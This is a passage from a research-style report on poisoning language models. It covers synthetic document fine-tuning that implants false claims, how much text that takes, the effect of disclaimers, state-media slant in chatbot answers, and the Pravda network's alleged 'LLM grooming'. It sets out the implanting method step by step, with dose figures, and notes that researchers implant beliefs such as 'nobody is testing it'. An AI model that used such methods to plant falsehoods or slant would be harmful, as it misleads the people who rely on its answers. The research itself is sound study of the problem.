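A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters has 36. The researchers converted the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction and found that the wrong answer became dominant mainly in layers 25 to 36. They then replaced a poisoned model's internal state with a clean model's partway through a question. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases, but it worked less well where the poisoned model preferred the wrong answer more strongly. The repair requires a clean copy of the same model, so it is more useful for locating the damage than for fixing it.

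The training also sharply lowered scores on a test of common sense, much more than similar training on unpoisoned text did. Early in training, a poisoned model could still justify a wrong answer fluently when asked, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. After 1,000 steps it gave the same wrong answers, but its justifications had broken down into repetition and fragments. Results from a model this damaged are a poor guide to how a few planted pages would affect a commercial chatbot.

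### Synthetic document fine-tuning

A more elaborate method comes from AI safety research. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to treat something untrue as true, for instance that nobody is testing it, so that they can see how it behaves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train a finished model on thousands of generated documents that take the claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims, each in a separate copy of Llama 3.3, a Meta assistant with 70 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

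1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks up specific documents of each type. It then writes them and revises them once.
3. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finished model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
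4. They train the assistant to predict the text of the whole collection, as in pretraining, but adjust only a small set of added weights.

The standard collection had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, and generating them cost around $80 per claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The evaluators tested whether the model would use the higher temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven.

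The models also gave the false version as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though every synthetic document was in English. The Qwen models in *Layer of Truth* gave more unclear answers in Russian, and Gaber and colleagues found little transfer between languages in small models trained on both languages. The much larger Llama model may share more knowledge between languages.

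### How much text, and for which claims

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. The models typically began to favour the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more documents. They sorted the claims into four groups, ranging from claims that nothing in the original training data contradicted to claims that conflict with basic science or history.

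| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Accepted readily, often plausible to the model beforehand |
| Earlier event | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour | Strongly established by 10,000 documents |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Strongly established by 10,000 documents |
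| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Needed more documents and often failed under scrutiny |

False claims were easier to implant when the model gave the false answer a higher probability before this training, and that probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. A false length for a minor tributary of the Danube should therefore be much easier to implant than the claim that the Danube is longer than the Volga. In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, training implanted the false claims at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones.

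The number of different documents may matter less than the amount of training. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller collection to keep the number of training steps the same, models adopted plausible claims about as readily, but obvious falsehoods less so. For one obvious falsehood, cutting the collection from 40,000 different documents to 2,000 lowered the share of false answers from 80 to 50 percent. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report good results at the safety organisation Apollo Research with about 9,600 documents, but these were four times as long, so the total was again about 20 million tokens. In several of their experiments, training three times on a third as many documents worked best.

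Whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or no institution made no clear difference to how far the models accepted it. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Variety among the documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made the models much more likely to apply the claim to related subjects. Someone who repeats 40 short texts about Citroen across thousands of pages might therefore change a chatbot's answer to "Citroen or Renault?" without changing much else.

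A plausible story can have an effect with much less text. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, about 4,500 of the 256,000 training tokens (1.76 percent) came from misleading Facebook posts. Three separately trained models then gave 5, 2 and 8 answers, out of 12 each, that asserted arson arrests. This effect is weaker and less reliable than what synthetic document fine-tuning aims for.

### An experiment that measures something else

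One result appears to put the requirement far lower, at around 100 documents per fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to avoid fine-tuning again for every claim, so they tried to build one model that would treat any claim placed between special tags in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with the relevant tagged fact placed before each document, and then tested it with tagged facts it had never been trained on.

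In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The table gives the results for 80 other facts. The last column leaves out responses in which the model mentioned the prompt as its source.

| Documents per training fact | Acted on the new fact | Acted on it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
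| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The paper's text gives the rate with one document per fact as 8 percent, but its table lists 8 percent for the original model and 21 percent for one document per fact.

These numbers measure how well the model learned a general habit of accepting tagged claims. They don't measure how many documents it takes to put a claim into a model's weights, because every claim in the test was in the prompt. That also explains why adding more documents about the same 40 facts helped so little, while adding more facts helped far more. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent with 100 training facts and 86 percent with 10,000. When Sutradhar and Roger implanted individual facts for comparison, they used 10,000 documents for each, the upper end of the range that Slocum and colleagues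 found.

The result weakly supports the idea that the 100 comparisons planted by Zhang and colleagues reinforced each other. It shows that training on many claims can teach a model a habit that extends to new ones, but the tags made the habit much easier to learn here.

### Repeating a claim and believing it

Researchers in this field often write that a model "believes" an implanted claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp, easily checked beliefs. A model might say the right temperature is 450°F but use 350°F in a recipe. Whether it believes the false claim depends on which of the two the researcher counts.

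Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by measuring several tendencies at once. They checked whether a model used the claim when the question didn't mention it, for example when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. The models mostly kept affirming the implanted claims in both tests, except for some of the obvious falsehoods, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model.

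Models that had only been told to pretend a false claim was true gave the false answer to simple questions about as readily as models fine-tuned on synthetic documents, but they often abandoned it when told to scrutinise their reasoning. This is good evidence that synthetic document fine-tuning does more than teach a model to pretend.

The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and varied its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to whether it found the errors, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one while reasoning in at most about 10 percent of cases. In one case, the model acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and settled on 450°F anyway. Later models reason for far longer and may be better at questioning what they have learned, so this finding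 could easily become outdated.

The team also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. A standard probe usually classed the false version of an implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the implanted claims, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may be responding to some quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise.

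These tests can give different results for the same claim. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Højmark and Scheurer's models, by contrast, could recall claims perfectly well but often failed to use them in practical tasks. The team had to leave out the ordinary web pages and the document marker to make the claims come up more.

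The capital-city experiment also fits the difference between recalling a claim and using it, since the false capitals seldom carried over into the guessing game. Tian and Rizoiu had trained those models on short statements, and the findings on document variety suggest that such text should change direct answers but have little effect beyond them.

A model can also learn part of a claim and miss the rest. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the bushfire posts so that the number of people and the description of what happened to them varied separately.

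| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% |
| 24 or 183 people charged over deliberately lit fires | None |

The passages with 24 arrests contained the correct number, but the models still learned a false story from them. A memorable story may be more useful than a precise figure to someone planting a claim. A correct figure from a model is also only weak evidence that it hasn't learned a false story.

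Opinions are harder still to test, since there is no true answer to compare them with. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted models' answers less the further the questions were from politics, but still affected their results on a test of gender bias.

### Documents that deny their own claims

Many web pages repeat a false claim in order to reject it. If a model learned the claim but not the rejection, fact-checkers could spread the claims they debunk.

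Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers at the top of every synthetic document. One version called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and another explained exactly which parts were false. The disclaimers weakened the model's belief only in the obvious falsehoods. More plausible claims took hold about as well as they did without disclaimers, even though the original model could easily tell that the documents were false when asked directly. The pretraining objective helps to explain this, because several hundred tokens after the disclaimer treat the claim as true, and training raises the probability of every one of them.

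A different instruction did keep the model from accepting the false claims. The training text consisted of chats in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers suspect that the model learned to play a role and kept that role separate from its normal answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, so the chat format seems to matter.

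In informal tests from 2026, described in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum user found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document below it was false. They accepted the document's claim significantly less when the document was attributed to a known fiction author or when a credible expert disputed it. The user suggests that such framings are closer to what models encounter in ordinary text. These tests are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that every form of denial fails.

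It also doesn't follow that fact-checks teach the claims they reject, because a good fact-check spends most of its length on the correct answer, while a document with a disclaimer still argues for the false claim throughout. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately including false claims as 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, with each claim marked as false and paired with a correction. The correction gives the model true text to learn from, which a bare warning doesn't. A page that reproduces a rumour in full under a short note saying it is untrue is more worrying.

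### From concentrated text to the web

In the standard mix for synthetic document fine-tuning, half the documents are about the false claim. If someone got 10,000 such documents into a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, one would appear about every 590 million tokens. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from each exposure to an invented fact fades as training continues on other text, and the gain would have far longer to fade between exposures here. For a well-known subject, the text in between would also contain many statements of the truth. Fine-tuning includes few such statements, because the random web pages in the mix seldom mention cake temperatures or Roman concrete.

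If only the absolute amount of text matters, the requirement of 1 to 5 million tokens might still carry over. At 50 tokens per comment, that would be 20,000 to 100,000 surviving comments. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, someone would have to post between 500,000 and 2.5 million comments, assuming no website removed any. If the share of the text matters instead, the experiments offer almost no guidance, because no planter could make one claim half of a web corpus.

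Adding clean text doesn't always weaken what a model has learned, at least during fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models trained on 600 poisoned examples meant to give them a certain persona. With up to 1,000 clean examples added, the persona appeared at most 8.3 percent of the time in the test that used the name Michael. With 20,000 added, it appeared 71.9 percent of the time in one model and 77.3 percent in another. But the effect depended on the kind of clean data, and a model almost never showed the persona when the clean examples were general instructions. Ordinary web text is also general, and learning a persona is different from learning a fact, so these results give little reason to expect that added clean text would help someone planting claims.

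The other artificial feature, that the false text comes last, may matter less than it seems. In one of the capital-city experiments, Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned models 2,048 further training updates on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. Answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. A researcher replying to Højmark and Scheurer reported that a model with 120 billion parameters still acted on implanted facts when supervised fine-tuning came after the synthetic documents. In both tests, though, the claim was firmly in place before the later training. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences that were weaker from the start, and supervised fine-tuning removed most of them.

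Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. If 40,000 consistent documents can't make a model defend an inverse cube law of gravity, a few thousand comments scattered across the web are very unlikely to. The successes with plausible claims show that a large model can thoroughly absorb a falsehood, but not whether scattered text could give it enough exposure.

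## State-controlled media and the tone of model answers

Governments that control their news media publish far more text than anyone could post in comments under travel articles, and they usually make it free to read. Researchers can therefore study how slanted text affects commercial models without planting any. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such media already make chatbots from American companies more favourable to some governments. They combined six studies, five of them about China, because no single experiment could establish this.

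The work on China focuses on what the researchers call state-coordinated text, which they took from two sources. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries approved news and teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### State-coordinated text in a web corpus

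The researchers first looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus of cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl pages. They scored the similarity of documents by their five-word sequences, from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical ones, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants read pairs just above that cut-off to judge whether one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. One assistant found copying in 86 percent of the pairs and the other in 95 percent.

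About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or Chinese news websites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. The list of known sites was probably incomplete, but official wording had spread well beyond official pages. A developer who blocked government and news sites would still collect most of the matching text.

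Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. However, this ratio compares text copied onto any website with pages from a single website. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found matches in 0.13 percent of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1.

The 1.64 percent is also a share of documents, and most matched pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article. If those passages made up a tenth of the text on each page, they would be about 0.16 percent of the Chinese text. That is still more than the 0.1 percent at which Zhang and colleagues planted their comparisons, although it would be a much smaller share of a multilingual corpus. The search also missed a lot of government-influenced text. Match rates rose when the researchers added articles from Xinhua, the largest state news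 agency, and transcripts of the main television news.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that their models had memorised state-coordinated text. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished this text from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 that were typical of the other text. Then they gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the real one.

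The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases from ordinary web text. The rate fell by about half under a stricter definition of a near match. One completed phrase was a slogan about taking guidance from Xi Jinping's thought and strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses". The phrases from ordinary web text included standard notices that a site doesn't endorse the articles it reprints.

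The predictability of slogans doesn't explain the result. The team counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX, and found more for the state-coordinated openings than for the others.

This is good evidence that the models were trained on official wording, but not that they were trained on particular newspaper articles, since the same slogans appear on many other sites. The researchers also tested random three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles. The models reproduced some of these, which is better evidence that the training data included whole articles. A model's ability to complete a slogan doesn't mean its answers favour the government.

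### Adding state news to a model's training

To find out whether such text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
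- general web text from CulturaX of similar length, without documents that resembled state-coordinated text

The copy trained on general web text controls for the possibility that any Chinese text makes the model more favourable to China's government. The copy trained on other newspaper articles controls for the effect of political coverage in a state-controlled press, so any further difference in the copy trained on scripted articles should come from the scripting. The researchers then trained every copy to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English.

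They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the government. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Those documents had at most 512 tokens each, so at most 3.3 million in total. Slocum and colleagues typically needed a similar amount, 1 to 5 million tokens, to make a model begin to favour one false claim.

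All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The table summarises two answers from each model after 64,000 training examples.

| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
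| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but with problems such as government influence on results |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, with strict supervision |

The answers about autocracy match the amount of state control over the text, but the answers about elections don't, because the model trained on general web text gave a more positive answer than the one trained on ordinary state-controlled news. Single answers like these don't reliably indicate the average, but they show that removing obvious state-coordinated text doesn't leave a neutral set of Chinese web pages, since people wrote many of those pages under the same censorship.

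Another weakness is that the researchers matched topics only by broad category, such as local politics or business and finance, when they compared the two kinds of news. Scripted articles may still deal more often with party congresses and national leaders, so some of their extra effect may come from the subject instead of the script.

The "almost 80 percent" figure also counts wins, not their size, so many small changes in tone could produce it. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated each answer on its own as positive or not, and scripted news again produced the biggest increase in positive answers. The main results held when the team repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

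When the team translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect shrank for all three sets. This matters for commercial models, whose developers may do much more post-training in Chinese than the researchers did. The result also fits Graf and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning removes much of a planted preference.

One of the paper's referees objected that a small model trained almost entirely on government text would obviously start to repeat it, whereas commercial models are trained on such text mixed with neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues replied that official wording makes up a large part of the Chinese text on sensitive subjects, and that the instruction training came after the state news. But they agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training, and they present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. Its main weakness,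 shared with other experiments that further train finished models, is that the slanted text was concentrated and came late.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In the Llama experiment, scripted news changed answers most in Chinese, less in Japanese and Korean, which share only some tokens with Chinese, and somewhat in English. The researchers could then test whether commercial models also answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, as they should if they had learned from state media in the same way.

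They asked GPT-3.5 matching questions in both languages, including whether a named leader was a dictator and whether a given institution represented the people. They then translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language, and nine assistants compared the two without knowing which language each was originally written in. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

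That 52.8 percent is an average over countries with quite different results. In a larger test, with 828 questions and language models as judges, answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in either language. But for several models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea. This could be because Chinese state media cover friendly governments favourably, or because Chinese text in general tends to avoid criticising authoritarian governments.

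| Model | China questions on which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

In both families, the gap was wider in the larger model. Two pairs can't establish a trend, since the models also differ in ways other than size, but there is no sign here that the problem disappears as models improve. The language models used as judges don't seem to have caused the result, because correcting their verdicts with a sample of human judgements barely changed it.

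Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All the prompts mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The team added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites after a referee doubted that WildChat's volunteers were typical users. The answers to both sets were again more favourable in Chinese.

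In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A student may have to hand in a favourable essay, so a slanted answer doesn't always mislead the person who asked for it.

### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the media causes the difference, the same difference should appear in other countries. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. A government has more influence over what people write in a language when most of its speakers live in that government's country. Spanish would be a poor choice because no single government controls most Spanish-language media.

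The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language.

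This result helps rule out ordinary patriotism as the explanation. If people everywhere wrote more kindly about their own country in their own language, answers in Danish should favour Denmark just as answers in Turkmen favour Turkmenistan. The pattern was largely the same when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, or used other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States instead of the country where the language is spoken.

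A correlation across countries can't identify the cause, because countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, education and how much their citizens publish online. Only ten of the 37 countries fell into the two lowest categories of press freedom, and the lowest category included both India and Turkmenistan, whose media have little in common.

The results for political leaders fit the theory less well. State media cover leaders heavily, but questions about them produced much smaller differences than questions about countries or institutions, especially in the Claude models. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians. The choice of leaders may also have hidden an effect. For each country, the researchers asked about up to two leaders in power and two from the opposition. State media should praise the first group and criticise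 the second, so combining them could cancel out the differences. Separate results for the two groups would test the theory better.

### Other explanations for the difference

The answers clearly differ by language, but the reason is less certain. The models in these audits search the web only if a developer gives them a search tool, so the difference should come from their weights. Retrieval can also slant answers, since AI systems cite a country's state-controlled media more often in that country's language than in English, according to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026).

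If the favourable tone comes from the weights, Chinese text may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state-coordinated news. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because general web text also made the answers more favourable. But censorship may explain much of that text's positive tone. A government that controls the media can remove critical statements or discourage people from writing them, while someone posting comments can only add favourable ones. The audits can't separate the effect of more favourable text from the effect of less critical text, so they don't show what the same amount of favourable text would do on an open web full of replies.

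Post-training might also differ by language. If a company trains its model mostly on English examples, its answers in Chinese may stay closer to the web text. The team replied to a referee that such training often carries over between languages and that companies presumably don't train their models to favour authoritarian governments, which would make the slant's survival notable. But uneven post-training could explain why the slant survived more in Chinese than in English, even if state media caused it. Nobody can check this without access to the companies' models before post-training.

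A model may also adapt its answer to the reader. A question in simplified Chinese probably comes from someone in or from mainland China, and a model trained to please users might soften its criticism for them. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests that varied both the language and what the model knew about the user. Changing one while holding the other fixed would show how much of the gap depends on who seems to be asking.

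Developers' own choices can matter more than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99 percent of the questions that Waight and colleagues asked. Chinese regulations and post-training could explain that difference even if web text had no effect. But Ozerov found that some Chinese models criticise the government, and one answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

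The most direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one on a normal corpus and one on the same corpus without the state-coordinated text, and give them identical post-training. The researchers say that training many models this way would be too expensive. Small models like those of Graf and colleagues would be cheaper, but their answers to political questions might be too poor to compare. Until someone runs this test, the case depends on how consistent six imperfect studies are with one another. Together, the studies make it likely that state-controlled media contribute to the difference between languages, but they don't establish how much.

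The audits also used models from 2023 and 2024, which are several generations old. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues use the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026 to repeat the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the study of 37 countries. They report that the findings held. They did not repeat the Llama experiment, which provides the only direct evidence of cause.

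### Why languages with less text may be easier to tilt

If a state news agency publishes 100,000 articles in a language that already has 200 million web pages, they make up about 0.05 percent of the new total. In a language with one million pages, they would make up about 9 percent. Independent newspapers, foreign broadcasters and critics abroad also publish less in a small language, so fewer pages contradict the official account.

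Some languages are already close to this situation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media supply up to 17.8 percent of all web data in Uyghur. The 1.64 percent figure for Chinese isn't directly comparable, because it counts copied text on any website rather than pages from state media.

A model that shared everything it learned between languages would be less vulnerable, since criticism in English would also affect its answers in Uyghur. Gaber and colleagues found that small models share very little, though larger models shared more. Post-training data is probably scarcer in small languages too, which leaves developers fewer chances to correct a slant.

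The same lack of text could instead make a model fall back on what it learned in English. Waight and colleagues found evidence of both effects when they asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. They checked each answer against the official schedule for the relevant country. Where that schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the right age about 8 percent of the time for a country with 60 percent of the language's speakers, and 17 percent for a country with 98 percent. Official text therefore seems to have more influence in a language spoken mainly in one country. But all three models gave the American age more often than any other, whatever the language.

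The study of 37 countries provides little evidence about the smallest languages, because the team excluded those that GPT-4o translated poorly. Their greater vulnerability is therefore still a prediction, though a reasonable one. There is better evidence that state media makes up a large share of their web text than that it affects models' answers.

### Slant without intent

A government can influence chatbots this way without intending to. Nearly all the scripted articles appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and were written for Chinese newspaper readers. Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning but believe that its influence on models has so far been unintentional, unlike that of covert campaigns designed to change models' answers.

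The problem is harder to deal with when no one intends it, because there may be no fake accounts or hidden network to find. Much of the text is ordinary news from openly official publishers, and other sites copy it for their own reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot about the National People's Congress gets the same wording as a reader of Xinhua, but without the source that would identify it as state media.

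State media may make up a larger share of future training data because state outlets can afford to keep their articles free, while many independent newspapers charge readers. Some independent newspapers have also gone to court to stop AI companies from using their work without payment.

Governments also now have a reason to write for models. Wang's *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (August 2026) reported a Chinese plan to produce and export high-quality training data. Newtalk's *紐時：中國輸出AI數據 北京論述影響全球知識體系* (2026) describes concern abroad that official narratives will spread with the data. The plan doesn't show that the data is slanted, but any slanted text in a ready-made dataset would reach the developers who train on it without a crawler having to find it first.

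## Campaign text found in crawls and in model memory

State newspapers are written for readers, and their text reaches training data as a by-product. Some other publishers have hardly any readers, and a few work under plans or contracts that mention chatbots. Reports on these campaigns often treat evidence for one of three separate claims as evidence for the others: that a publisher meant to influence models, that a crawler saved the text, and that a model learned it.

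### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often in machine translation. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU later sanctioned. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15.0 million articles between June 2023 and October 2026, on 88 sites in 47 languages. About 18,000 more appear every day.

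The term "LLM grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The report argues that the network's most likely audience is software, such as search engine crawlers and the programs that collect training data. Its sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped on some pages. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and they lasted 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. Russian propagandists have spent heavily elsewhere to reach people, so the report infers they would have built better sites if they had wanted human readers.

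The report also suggests two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and other publishers come across their material, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places.

Most of this evidence would look the same if the network were just a cheap attempt to appear in search results. Bulk publishing may also be meant to impress the network's funders. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The timing doesn't establish whether the network was aimed at language models either. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but one of its footnotes gives early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

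The copying is also ambiguous evidence for the grooming theory. Many of the sites offer an English version, so one English article can appear at dozens of addresses. A search engine can list them all, but a developer who removes duplicates from training data would keep only one. Removing duplicates leaves translations in place, so the 47 languages fit the theory better than the repeated English pages do.

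The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, telling a conference that the more diverse such information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". His remark shows that the idea of influencing AI training was circulating among people sympathetic to the Kremlin, but not that the network's operators had adopted it. It is plausible but unproven that they intended to reach models.

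The network's output has also caused confusion. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project counted articles on ten of the 97 sites over 48 hours each and extrapolated to at least 3.6 million a year. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for 34 European languages, gives this as the number published in 2024. But CheckFirst's totals imply that the network published only about 3 million articles from June 2023 to the end of 2024. The extrapolation was too low for 2025, when the network published 6.8 million.

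### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Web crawls don't capture every published article. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English site and found 37 up to November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

The increase is real, but some of it may come from the network's move from separate domains to subdomains of news-pravda.com around the middle of 2024. The audit appears to have counted only the newer domain. If so, the figure of 37 excludes pages that the crawler saved at the old English address.

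DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap, a file that lists the address of every article and makes the site easy to crawl. Ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps to appear in search results, so having one doesn't show why anyone wrote the text.

The crawler still missed most of the site. By October 2026 the English site had 2.4 million articles, according to CheckFirst. Even allowing for a year's growth, the 40,000 pages were probably a few percent of those available. If they had all been in a single Common Crawl release of about 2 billion pages, they would have made up 0.002 percent of it. But they were spread over several releases, and some would fail a developer's filters.

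That share also covers every subject the site reports on, much of it ordinary news. The American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles that the American site published on one day in January 2025, and 20 were about an air accident in Washington. The text supporting any one false claim is a far smaller share than 0.001 percent, the lowest rate at which Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference.

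The Pravda network might matter more on subjects with so little reliable text that a few sources can dominate, which researchers call data voids. Alyukov and colleagues found very specific claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that appeared only in Pravda stories. Such a claim, like a false length for a minor tributary, would need few copies to influence a model. These claims are therefore a better place to look for an effect of Pravda text on model weights than questions about who invaded Ukraine.

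An earlier search produced much larger numbers. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 against a list of 306 domains associated with the network and reported nearly 2 million matches for 2024. But there were already 880,000 matches for 2020, before the network existed. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and is common in newspaper names, including those of a large Slovak daily and one of Ukraine's main news sites. Slovak and Ukrainian text made up 68 percent of the matches, which suggests that the list caught many ordinary newspapers.

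Brandizzi estimates that only about 2.68 percent of the matching documents were hardcore propaganda. The analysis leaves out English. Brandizzi also found matches in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, at a rate of 30 per million documents in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi takes the higher rate in the high-quality part as a sign that filters struggle to detect subtle propaganda. However, if many of the matches came from real newspapers, a working quality filter should produce the same pattern.

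The network's claims may also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, nearly four fifths of them in Russian and Ukrainian. A link may help a crawler find the site, though it doesn't itself put the linked article into a training corpus. The Wikipedia sentence that cites the article may also repeat its claim, on a page that developers are keen to include in training data.

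A developer can also remove pages after the crawler has saved them. The *TildeOpen LLM* team excluded Pravda domains before training, along with others under EU sanctions. Olmo 3's web text ends in December 2024, just after Common Crawl began saving many pages from the English Pravda site, so it can contain very little of that site's text.

### What a large model could recite

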